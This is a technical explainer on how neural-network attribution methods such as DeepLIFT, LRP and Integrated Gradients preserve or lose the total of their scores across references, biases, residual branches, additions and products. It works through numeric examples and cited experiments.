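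### Why the reference has to run through the network

In the proof, Δyⱼ is both the change that the earlier neurons' contributions must add up to and the change that the later multipliers apply to. The total stays the same from layer to layer only if these are the same number. Shrikumar and colleagues ensure this by choosing a reference only for the input and running it through the network to get the reference activations of all other neurons.

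If each neuron's reference is instead its average activation over the data, the references are consistent across weighted sums but generally not across ReLUs, because a ReLU's average output can differ from the ReLU of its average input. For example, in the model 3 × ReLU(x), with x equal to −2 or 2 equally often, the average of x is 0 and ReLU(0) is 0, but the average of the ReLU is 1 and the average output is 3.

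At x = 2, the ReLU is 1 above its average, so it contributes 3 to the output. This matches the output's distance from its average, 6 − 3. But the ReLU rises by 2 when x moves from 0 to 2, so a rule that computes the multiplier from the function itself gets 2/2 = 1. The attribution of x is then 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, twice the total at the ReLU layer.

Dividing the ReLU's recorded change by the input's instead gives a multiplier of ½ and the right total, but this method fails for other inputs. At x = 0.5 the ReLU is 0.5 below its average, so the multiplier is −1, even though a ReLU never falls when its input rises. At x = 0 the input's change is 0, so no multiplier can produce the ReLU's change of −1. Setting every neuron's reference to zero causes a similar problem for functions that don't return 0 at 0, such as the sigmoid, which returns ½.

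The safe way to compare an input with a whole set of references is to run DeepLIFT separately with each reference and average the attributions, which then sum to f(x) minus the average output on the references. Chen and colleagues recommend this because Shapley values for a set of references are also averages of the values for each reference. They tested it on a network that classifies small photographs. With a completely black reference, dark pixels got little attribution even where they seemed important to the picture. Those pixels got much larger attributions with 1,000 random training images as references.

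### Rescale and RevealCancel

Example B, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows that the Rescale rule can miss the influence of an input, here x₂. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), the ReLU's input changes from 0 to −1, but its output is 0 in both runs, so its multiplier is 0 and no attribution passes back through it. Only the direct route from x₁ to the output remains, so the attributions are (1, 0).

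The RevealCancel rule looks for changes that have cancelled out inside a neuron. It splits the change in the non-linear function's input into a positive part p and a negative part n, and treats them as two players in a Shapley calculation. If s′ is the reference value of the function's input, the output changes credited to the two parts are

Δy⁺ = ½[g(s′ + p) − g(s′)] + ½[g(s′ + p + n) − g(s′ + n)],

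Δy⁻ = ½[g(s′ + n) − g(s′)] + ½[g(s′ + p + n) − g(s′ + p)].

Each line averages the effect of adding one part before the other part and after it. When we add the two lines, the g(s′ + p) and g(s′ + n) terms cancel, leaving g(s′ + p + n) − g(s′). This is Δy, so the rule satisfies summation-to-delta.

In example B, x₁ changes the ReLU's input by p = 1 and x₂ changes it by n = −2. Adding p first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and adding it after n changes nothing, so the average change is Δy⁺ = ½. Adding n first changes nothing, and adding it after p lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the average change is Δy⁻ = −½. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so the attribution of x₁ is 1 − ½ = ½ and that of x₂ is 0 + ½ = ½.

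The induction proof still works if each neuron has two entries, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. A neuron's total change can then be zero even when its parts are not, as with +2 and −2. When this happens, the linear rule passes half of each part to the positive part of the next neuron and half to the negative part. Setting the multipliers to zero would also preserve the total, but it would lose contributions that might matter in another layer.

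Chen and colleagues describe Rescale as a Shapley calculation that puts all inputs of a neuron into one group, and RevealCancel as one that uses two groups. Within a group, each input gets credit in proportion to its weighted change. More groups would come closer to real Shapley values, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the two rules on artificial DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns, which is similar to taking a minimum. With the Rescale rule, one of the patterns sometimes got a score of zero or less even though both were present. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had the same problem. RevealCancel corrected it when used on the fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

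Using RevealCancel on every layer made the scores noisier. Because it measures the effect of the positive part of a change without the negative part, it can give credit to an input of a neuron even if that neuron never became active. The best combination for the DNA task was Rescale on the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in short stretches of the sequence, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer. But on images of handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Both rules preserve the total, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them.

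### Complete totals at hidden layers

The induction proof also shows that the contributions of hidden neurons are complete. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compare DeepLIFT with a version of Integrated Gradients for hidden layers. As the input moves in a straight line from the reference, the activations of a hidden layer follow a path that is usually curved. Applying the path formula to this curve gives contributions that sum to Δ for the same reason as before.

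In a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons that were furthest from their reference activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' contributions. They tested only part of each layer because resetting all of a layer's neurons changes the output by exactly the sum of their contributions.

| Method | Mean absolute error, first convolutional layer | Mean absolute error, second convolutional layer | Running time in seconds |
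|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422 | 146 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients for neurons, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 |

The version with both rules was clearly better in the second layer and slightly better in the first. DeepLIFT was also much faster, though more efficient batching would speed up Integrated Gradients.

### The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

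LRP calls its scores relevance. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x), and each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much they added to its weighted sum. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and the weight of its connection to neuron j is wᵢⱼ, it adds zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The full sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues sends neuron i the amount

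Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all neurons j in the layer above. The non-linear function doesn't appear in the rule, because a neuron's relevance passes through it unchanged.

Without biases, the terms zᵢⱼ sum to zⱼ, so the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ sum to 1 and neuron j passes exactly Rⱼ to the layer below. Summing over all neurons j shows that the layer below has the same total relevance as the layer above. The same holds for every layer down to the input, so the relevances of the input features sum to f(x).

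Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) express this condition with matrices in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. Each layer has a matrix whose column j lists the fractions of Rⱼ that neuron j passes to the neurons below. A rule conserves relevance if every column sums to 1, and the columns of a product of such matrices also sum to 1.

Many rules satisfy the condition. The β-rule, for example, divides 1 + β times the neuron's relevance among the positive zᵢⱼ and −β times among the negative ones. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives (3, −1), and the β-rule gives (2, 0) for β = 0 and (4, −2) for β = 1. All three pairs sum to 2.

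Conservation also doesn't limit the size of individual scores. With β = 0, all fractions lie between 0 and 1, so when the output is positive, no feature can score higher than the output. With β above 0, positive and negative scores can both grow from layer to layer while their sum stays the same. Binder and colleagues prove that the sum of the positive scores after t layers is at most 2^(t−1)(1 + β)^t times the starting relevance.

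### Relevance absorbed by biases and the stabiliser

If neuron j has a bias bⱼ, the terms zᵢⱼ sum to zⱼ − bⱼ instead of zⱼ. The neuron's inputs then receive only Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the bias absorbs the rest.

The basic rule also has a numerical problem. If zⱼ is close to zero, dividing by it can produce extremely large scores. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to the denominator when zⱼ is zero or positive, and subtract it when zⱼ is negative. For positive zⱼ, the inputs now receive

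Rⱼ × (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε)),

so the stabiliser absorbs relevance too. As ε grows, all scores shrink towards zero.

The table shows the effect in a network of one ReLU neuron. Its two features add 3 and −1 to the weighted sum.

| Bias | ε | Output | Scores | Sum of scores | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 3, −1 | 2 | −1 |
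| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4, −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.67, −0.89 | 1.78 | 2.22 |

With the bias of −1, the absorbed amount is negative, so the features get more relevance than the output had.

In example A, the bias absorbs all the relevance. At (1, 1) the ReLU returns 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant in 1 − h. The ReLU gets no relevance to pass back, so the features' scores are (0, 0) and don't add up to the output.

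Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share among the inputs. A simple way is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the fractions sum to 1. With a bias of 2 and no stabiliser, the scores in the table become (6, −2), which sum to the output of 4. This doesn't help in example A, where the only non-bias term is zero, so the rule would divide 0 by 0.

DeepLIFT doesn't lose anything to biases because it distributes changes from a reference, and the biases cancel in those changes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the Rescale rule in the form of LRP in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i becomes (zᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ′) / (zⱼ − zⱼ′), where the primes mark values on the reference.

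### When the methods give the same scores

Under some conditions, LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient times input give identical scores. To see why, suppose that the relevance of every neuron in some layer is its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = xⱼcⱼ. This is true at the output, where the factor is 1. The basic rule then gives the layer below

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) xⱼcⱼ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ/zⱼ) cⱼ.

This is again an activation times a factor, so the same form holds in every layer. The new factor is calculated like an ordinary gradient, except that xⱼ/zⱼ, the non-linear function's output divided by its input, replaces the function's derivative. Ancona and colleagues prove this for LRP, assuming that ε is negligible and that the denominator includes the bias. For DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, they show that Δxⱼ/Δzⱼ replaces the derivative and that the last multiplication uses each feature's change from the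 reference.

Two equivalences follow from comparing these ratios:

- If all non-linear functions are ReLUs, LRP equals gradient times input. For a positive zⱼ, both the ratio xⱼ/zⱼ and the derivative are 1, and for a negative zⱼ both are 0.
- If the network has no biases and its non-linear functions return 0 at 0, LRP equals DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros. Every neuron is then 0 on the reference, so Δxⱼ/Δzⱼ is the same as xⱼ/zⱼ. The output on the reference is also 0, so the totals f(x) and Δ agree as well.

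A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions, so all three methods agree and gradient times input is complete. If a ReLU network has biases, LRP still equals gradient times input, but DeepLIFT generally differs from both. In Example A, which has biases, LRP gives scores of (0, 0) and DeepLIFT gives (½, ½).

The condition at zero matters for sigmoids because a sigmoid returns ½ at 0. The ratio xⱼ/zⱼ therefore becomes huge when zⱼ is small, and only the stabiliser limits it. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores in experiments on networks with sigmoid or softplus functions. They suspect these large ratios are the cause.

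The ratios also make the methods easier to program, since replacing the derivative of each non-linear function with its ratio turns a standard gradient calculation into DeepLIFT. Captum's *DeepLift* implementation uses this formulation and supports only the Rescale rule.

Ancona and colleagues found that attributions from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients usually correlated strongly, and they consider DeepLIFT a good, faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. This doesn't hold for networks that multiply activations with each other, where their formulation of DeepLIFT isn't complete.

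### The same function with different scores

Because DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure, its scores can depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Their inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but then both networks return 0, so F and G have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and on the reference (0, 0) it is 0. The rules above give these scores for x₁ and x₂:

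| Method | Network F | Network G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| LRP, biases in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |

The Rescale scores differ because the threshold of 1 is in a different place in each network. In F, it's in the last ReLU, whose input rises by 2 while its output rises by only 1. The multiplier is therefore ½, which reduces the contributions of x₁ and x₂ from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In G, the threshold is in a ReLU that only x₁ passes through, so the threshold reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2 and doesn't affect that of x₂.

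Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because the chain rule doesn't hold for ratios of finite changes. In a chain of neurons with one input each, though, the intermediate changes cancel, so the product of the ratios equals the ratio for the whole chain. The attributions depend on the network's structure when several features feed into one neuron and the rule applies the same ratio to all of them.

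They consider this a serious flaw, since training could arrive at either network by chance, and the attributions would then reflect an irrelevant detail. Integrated Gradients avoids it because gradients depend only on the function. RevealCancel also gives both networks the same scores here, but DeepLIFT doesn't guarantee this in general. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge the drawback and conclude that DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice despite its speed and results. Chen and colleagues, whose method has the same weakness, suggest using it to debug models or to find hypotheses worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer methods with stronger guarantees, or models simple enough to understand directly, where feasible.

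Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different scores, but this depends on how it treats biases. If the denominator leaves them out, the scores sum to the output but differ between F and G. If the denominator includes them, LRP equals gradient times input in these ReLU networks, so F and G get the same scores, but those scores sum to 2 while the output is 1.

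## Why does element-wise addition across branches preserve the total when other functions do not?

Most modern networks have branches rather than a single chain of layers. A network may process a photograph and a sensor signal separately and then join the results, or send a value both through a group of layers and around it. Attributions have to pass back through these branches too.

Element-wise addition preserves the total because the change in a sum is the sum of the changes. If a network adds two vectors of equal length, y = u + v, then Δy = Δu + Δv at every position. Most other functions have no such identity. For example, if u rises from 0 to 3 while v stays at 2, max(u, v) rises by only 1, although the larger of the two changes is 3.

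### Where branches join

Addition is a weighted sum in which both weights are 1, so DeepLIFT's linear rule gives each branch a multiplier of 1. Suppose y = u + v, and u rises by 3 while v falls by 1, so y rises by 2. If the multiplier from y to the output is 5, the chain rule for multipliers gives u and v a multiplier of 5 each. Their contributions are 15 and −5, which sum to 10, the same as y's contribution of 2 × 5.

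Giving both branches the full multiplier may look like double counting. But a multiplier is a rate per unit of change, and each branch applies it only to its own change. Relevance in LRP is an amount, so an addition has to divide it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) treats the addition as a linear layer with two weights of 1. The basic LRP rule then becomes

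Rᵤ = u/(u + v) × R and Rᵥ = v/(u + v) × R,

where R is the relevance of y. The two fractions sum to 1, so the branches together receive exactly R.

Weighted averages also preserve the total if the weights are fixed. If y = ¼u + ¾v, then Δy = ¼Δu + ¾Δv, and the multipliers are ¼ and ¾. By linearity, the same holds for a group of models that averages its members' predictions. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* lists linearity among the properties of Integrated Gradients. If the network computes the weights from the input, the merge is a product and needs a different rule.

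Concatenation places the branches' vectors end to end. Each position in the result comes from exactly one branch, so that branch receives the position's whole score. Concatenation is closely related to addition, because a linear layer applied to the concatenated vector computes the same thing as applying a separate linear layer to each branch and adding the results.

To preserve the total, every branch of an addition must receive its share of the relevance, even if we don't need to explain that branch. Some language models add two vectors for each word or word fragment (token), one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that LRP loses relevance if it ignores the position vectors. Suppose one entry of the token's vector is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 4. The token gets 3 and the position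 gets 1, so counting only the token's relevance leaves the total short by 1.

DeepLIFT doesn't have this problem when the reference text has the same length as the input. The position vectors are then identical in both runs, so their change is zero and they get no share of Δ. LRP has to give them a share because it divides the whole output rather than the change.

### Where one value feeds several branches

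Suppose a value z feeds two branches, u = 3z and v = −z, and the network adds them, so y = 2z. When z rises from 0 to 2, u rises by 6 and v falls by 2, so y rises by 4. Propagating attributions backward gives z a score of 6 through u and −2 through v. Adding these scores gives 4, which equals Δy, whereas taking their mean gives 2 and taking their maximum gives 6.

The chain rule for multipliers and the basic LRP rule already contain this sum. Mistakes arise when someone writes a separate rule for each type of layer. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. One branch processes an image of the vibration signal, and another processes statistics about its frequencies. The network concatenates their outputs, sends the result both through a group of recurrent layers and around them, and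 then adds the outputs of the two routes.

In the backward pass, the paper's formulas halve the relevance at the addition and then average the two amounts that return to the concatenated vector. A relevance of 10 becomes 5 and 5, which average to 5, so half the total is lost. Summing them would restore the 10. The pseudocode in the same paper adds the two parts of a residual connection, so the software may not follow the formulas. Averaging halves all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the image and the frequencies. But the scores no longer account for the whole estimate, even though the paper names conservation as the principle behind LRP.

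### Seven ways to combine the same scores

A small network shows what different aggregation functions do to the total. It adds two linear branches:

f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁ − x₂) + (−2x₁ + 2x₂).

With the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the first branch gives the features scores of (3, −1), which sum to 2. The second gives them (−2, 2), which sum to 0. The branches' outputs change by 2 and 0, so Δ = 2. Since f simplifies to x₁ + x₂, the correct attributions are (1, 1).

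| Aggregation function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Minimum | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Root mean square | 2.55 | 1.58 | 4.13 |
| Product | −6 | −2 | −8 |

All seven functions are element-wise, because each combines the two scores of one feature without using the other feature's scores. Only the sum gives the right total. The mean would be right for a network that averages its branches, since the output change would then be 1.

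The problem with the maximum goes beyond a wrong scale, because the total of the maxima depends on how each branch spreads its scores over the features, while Δ depends only on the branches' totals. If we replace the second branch with 2x₁ − 2x₂, its scores become (2, −2). The branch totals are still 2 and 0, so Δ is still 2, but the maxima are now 3 and −1, and their total falls from 5 to 2. The new total matches Δ only by coincidence.

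### Why only weighted sums work

This observation leads to a general condition. Let h(a, b) be an aggregation function that combines a feature's score a from one branch with its score b from the other. For n features, the branch totals are A = a₁ + … + aₙ and B = b₁ + … + bₙ. If both branches are complete, A and B equal the branches' changes, but the individual scores can be almost anything. The combined total must therefore depend only on A and B. In other words, there must be a function H such that

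h(a₁, b₁) + … + h(aₙ, bₙ) = H(A, B)

for any scores and any number of features.

With one feature, the equation reads h(a, b) = H(a, b), so H is the same function as h. Now add a second feature with scores of zero in both branches. The totals stay the same, so h(a, b) + h(0, 0) = h(a, b), and h(0, 0) must be 0. For two features with arbitrary scores, the equation becomes

h(a₁, b₁) + h(a₂, b₂) = h(a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂).

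This is Cauchy's functional equation in two variables, and mathematicians call its solutions additive functions. Setting b₁ and a₂ to zero gives h(a, b) = h(a, 0) + h(0, b), so h is a sum of two terms, each depending on only one branch.

Consider one of these parts, p(a) = h(a, 0). It satisfies p(a₁ + a₂) = p(a₁) + p(a₂), so p(2) = 2p(1), p(½) = ½p(1), and in general p(r) = r × p(1) for every fraction r. If p is continuous, the same must hold for all other numbers, because fractions come as close to them as we like. The same argument applies to the other part, so

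h(a, b) = αa + βb

for two constants α and β. Without continuity there are other solutions, but they take arbitrarily large values on every interval, however short, so they have no practical use.

The combined total is then αA + βB. If the network merges its branches as y = w₁u + w₂v + c, the constant c cancels and the output change is w₁A + w₂B. The two expressions are equal for all A and B only if α = w₁ and β = w₂. An element-wise function therefore preserves the total only if it is a weighted sum with the network's own weights. If the network merges its branches with a maximum or a product, no function of the scores alone can be complete in general, and a correct rule must also use the branches' values.

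The condition applies to functions that work on one feature at a time. A rule that uses all the features together can force the correct total by rescaling the scores, unless they sum to zero. For example, multiplying the maxima in the table, (3, 2), by 2/5 gives (1.2, 0.8), which sums to 2. The same rescaling would make random numbers complete, so an exact total is evidence about a method only if the method produces it without such a correction.

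### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, y = x + F(x). ResNet, a widely used family of image networks, and the Transformers behind today's language models consist mainly of such blocks. The skip connection carries x forward unchanged, the residual branch computes F(x) from x, and an addition joins the two.

If F(x) = ½x and x = 2, then y = x + F(x) = 3. When y has a relevance of 3, the skip connection receives 2 and the residual branch receives 1. Both amounts return to x, for a total of 2 + 1 = 3. If an implementation instead passes the full relevance down both routes, x receives 3 + 3 = 6.

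The total then doubles at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the scores at the input would sum to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the output. LRP multiplies relevance by fractions that don't depend on how much relevance arrives, so the scores are exactly 65,536 times those from a version that gives each route half. Dividing by this number corrects the total and leaves the ranking of the features unchanged. The share each route should get matters more.

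Several rules can divide the sum's relevance between the branches. The table applies them to an addition where the skip connection supplies 3, the residual branch supplies −1, and the sum has a relevance of 2.

| Rule at the addition | Skip connection | Residual branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the values | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Positive values count double | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Positive values only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
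| Equal halves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| In proportion to absolute values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Full relevance to both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first five rules conserve relevance, since conservation only requires the two shares to sum to 2. The residual branch lowered the output by 1, but its share ranges from −1 to +1 across these rules. Dividing in proportion to the values is the only rule here that gives each route what it added to y. Splitting relevance equally gives the residual branch a share even when its layers return zero.

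In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) describe the proportional rule as standard and use it to train image classifiers that ignore backgrounds. During training, they compute the relevance of each image's background and penalise the network for it. One of their variants counts only positive values. The rule that favours positive values without ignoring negative ones comes from *Disentangled Explanations*, where a parameter γ sets how strongly the rule favours positive values. The table uses γ = 1.

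The proportional rule has a drawback: it can produce very large scores. If one route supplies 1,001 and the other −1,000, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 1,001 and −1,000. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that addition conserves relevance, then uses a similar example to show that the scores can still explode. The large scores in this example are accurate because two large values do almost cancel. DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros would give the same scores. They are still awkward to display or pass through further layers.

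The paper's remedy is to rescale each branch as a whole. If the scores of the two branches sum to A and B, the branches' new totals are

R × |A|/(|A| + |B|) and R × |B|/(|A| + |B|).

These sum to R, and when R is positive both lie between 0 and R. In the example, each route gets about ½. But if a branch's scores sum to a negative number, the rescaling reverses the sign of every score in it, so the branch's total becomes positive. The rescaling is also undefined when a branch's scores sum to exactly zero, as the second branch's did in the comparison of aggregation functions.

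### Testing different splits on ResNet

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, introduced the equal and absolute-value splits, which they call symmetric and ratio-based splitting. They argue that the original LRP can't handle skip connections that resize their input, as some in ResNet do. Bassi and colleagues' work suggests that it can, because they treat the resizing layers as ordinary convolutions and divide the relevance at the addition as usual.

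Otsuki and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the predicted probability with the total relevance at three points: the input of the last block, the input of the first block, and the image itself. The totals matched the probability at all three.

Otsuki and colleagues then tested how well the scores rank pixels, using 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from a collection of bird photographs. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in order of their scores, highest first, while the deletion test removes them in the same order. Good scores should make the predicted probability rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. The final metric is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, in percent.

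| Method | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, their baseline version | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 45.3 | 37.1 |
| Score-CAM | 45.7 | 35.5 |
| LRP with ratio-based splitting | 58.2 | 54.5 |

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM build coarse maps from the activations of a late layer. The new method beat both by a wide margin, but conservation can't be the reason, because Integrated Gradients is also complete and scored close to zero.

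In further experiments, Otsuki and colleagues tested each split twice, once with relevance flowing through all skip connections and once with none flowing through those that leave their input unchanged. All four versions conserve relevance.

| Unchanged skip connections | Symmetric | Ratio-based |
|---|---|---|
| Get no relevance | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Get relevance | 51.7 | 54.5 |

The choice of split changes the evaluation score by at most about three points. Rounding at the end of the method has a larger effect. Otsuki and colleagues first add up the attributions of each pixel's colour channels, which preserves the total, and then round the sums to a few evenly spaced levels. In the version they tested, rounding raised the evaluation score from 37.6 to 51.0. Without it, the method scored only half a point higher than Grad-CAM.

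Rounding is an element-wise function that isn't a weighted sum, so it generally changes the total. The conservation check used the relevance scores from before rounding, so the maps that did so well in the insertion and deletion tests are not the ones that add up to the prediction.

Even with rounding, the method did no better than Grad-CAM's average on 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet images. Otsuki and colleagues judged that, of the 100 worst cases, the highlighted area was too small in 40, too large in 25, and in the wrong place in 35. They also noticed grid patterns in maps from ratio-based splitting but did not explain the patterns.

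### When the two routes come back on different scales

A method that doesn't conserve relevance inside its layers has another problem at residual blocks. To avoid LRP's division by weighted sums, which can be close to zero, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, multiply each weighted activation by the score of the neuron above and divide by the number of inputs to that neuron. They describe the result as conservation up to a factor.

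This is a weak guarantee, because any two non-zero totals differ by some factor. Under the rule, each neuron scales its score by its own weighted sum. Two neurons with equal scores but weighted sums of 2 and 10 pass on amounts in the ratio 1 to 5, so the factor varies across inputs and layers.

The overall scale of the scores doesn't affect how features compare with each other in a simple chain of layers, but it does in a residual block, because the skip connection returns its scores unchanged while the residual branch returns scores that several layers have shrunk or enlarged. Suppose the skip connection and the residual branch start with totals of 6 and 4 at the end of the block, and the residual branch shrinks its 4 to 0.01 on the way back. Adding the two gives 6.01, so the residual branch has almost no influence on the result.

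Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each route before adding them, so that its total at the start of the block equals its total at the end. In the example, the residual scores would be multiplied by 400, and the sum would be 10 again. Without this step, they found visible artefacts in the maps for ResNet. Rescaling requires the division they wanted to avoid, which is a problem when a route's total is close to zero. They name skip connections as the one exception to their rule. Rescaling also corrects only each route's total, so any distortion that the layers in the residual branch caused in the proportions between features remains.

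### Combining finished attributions

The linearity condition also applies after an attribution method has finished, when people often combine several scores for the same feature, for example from different references, colour channels or inputs. A weighted sum of these scores gives a total we can interpret, provided we know which quantity it should match.

As with DeepLIFT, the mean attributions over several references sum to f(x) minus the average output on those references. In example A, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), Integrated Gradients gives the input (1, 1) attributions of (½, ½) with the reference (0, 0), and (0, 0) with the reference (1, 0). Their mean is (¼, ¼), which sums to ½. This equals the output of 1 at (1, 1) minus the average output of ½ on the two references. The mean gives the right total here because the output change is also averaged over the references. It gave the wrong total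 for branches, whose outputs the network adds.

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, use the same idea to summarise a whole dataset. They wanted to know which brain regions contain information about a picture a person is looking at. They decided that a region's score must be the sum of the scores of its parts. They had also considered reporting the highest score in each region, but a maximum is sensitive to outliers in noisy brain scans.

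Their method also makes the scores of all regions sum to a meaningful number, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true values. Let c be the true value for an input and c̄ its average over the data. The dataset score of feature j is

average of φⱼ × (c − c̄), divided by σ_f σ_c,

where σ_f and σ_c are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. To find the total, add up the attributions φⱼ for each input first. By completeness they sum to f(x) minus the average output on the references. That average is a constant, and it drops out because c − c̄ averages to zero. What remains is the average of f(x) × (c − c̄) divided by the two standard deviations, which is the correlation.

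One of Lelièvre and Chen's models predicts a picture's contrast from brain activity, and its predictions correlate at 0.56 with the true values. The scores of all parts of the visual cortex therefore sum to 0.56. The first visual area, V1, has a strongly positive score, while its neighbours V2 and V3 have negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that the model uses V2 and V3 to correct overestimates based on V1.

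Adding absolute values does not preserve the total, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel. A pixel in a colour image has three features, for red, green and blue. If their attributions are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, the pixel's total is 0.1, but the absolute values sum to 0.9. Shrikumar and colleagues keep the total by adding the three scores with their signs, but the maps they print show only positive scores. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog sums absolute values and uses the result to dim unimportant pixels. This is reasonable for a picture, but a region's brightness no longer measures how much of the prediction the region accounts for.

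Root mean squares over a dataset have the same effect. Suppose two features get attributions of (2, −1) on one input and (−2, 3) on another, so the output change is 1 both times. The mean attributions are (0, 1), which sum to the average output change of 1. But the first feature's mean is 0 even though it had a large effect on both inputs. The root mean squares are 2 and about 2.24, which show that both features matter but sum to 4.24, a total that no longer corresponds to any output. Someone who wants to know how strongly a feature affects the model in general may well prefer root mean squares anyway.

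A method can rank tokens better when its scores don't preserve the total. After restoring the relevance of the position vectors, *Revisiting LRP* computes each token's final score from positive contributions only, which breaks conservation again. On a film-review test of how well the scores rank tokens, the method reached 0.796 with this restriction and 0.759 without it.

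## What happens to the total where branches are multiplied or compete in a maximum or softmax?

At an addition, each branch's contribution depends only on its own change. At a product, it also depends on the other branch's value, and at a maximum or softmax, it depends on how the branches compare. Several rules account for this and preserve the total, but gradient times input, the usual starting point, counts a product twice and passes almost nothing back through a normalisation layer.

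### Why gradient times input counts a product twice

Let y = uv. The derivative of y with respect to u is v, so gradient times input gives u a score of uv. By the same calculation, v also gets uv. For u = 3 and v = 5, the output is 15 but the scores sum to 30.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions shows how gradient times input changes the total at many other steps. If multiplying all of a step's inputs by any positive number c multiplies its outputs by cᵏ, the total at the inputs is k times the total at the outputs.

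| Step | k | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, ReLU, maximum | 1 | Unchanged |
| Product of two branches | 2 | Doubled |
| Product of three branches | 3 | Tripled |
| Division by the inputs' own standard deviation | 0 | Lost |

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves that relevance propagation of this kind generally doesn't conserve the total at a matrix multiplication. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so each matrix receives the full relevance.

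*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same doubling in Mamba, a family of models for text and other sequences. Each Mamba block multiplies its main signal by a gate, a second branch that uses the same input to compute how much of the signal to let through. The scores from both factors go back to that input, so the total doubles at every gate, and ten gates in a row would multiply it by 1,024.

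### The exact rule for a product

Suppose the factors have the values u′ and v′ on the reference and u and v on the input. The change in their product splits into two parts:

uv − u′v′ = (u − u′)(v + v′)/2 + (v − v′)(u + u′)/2.

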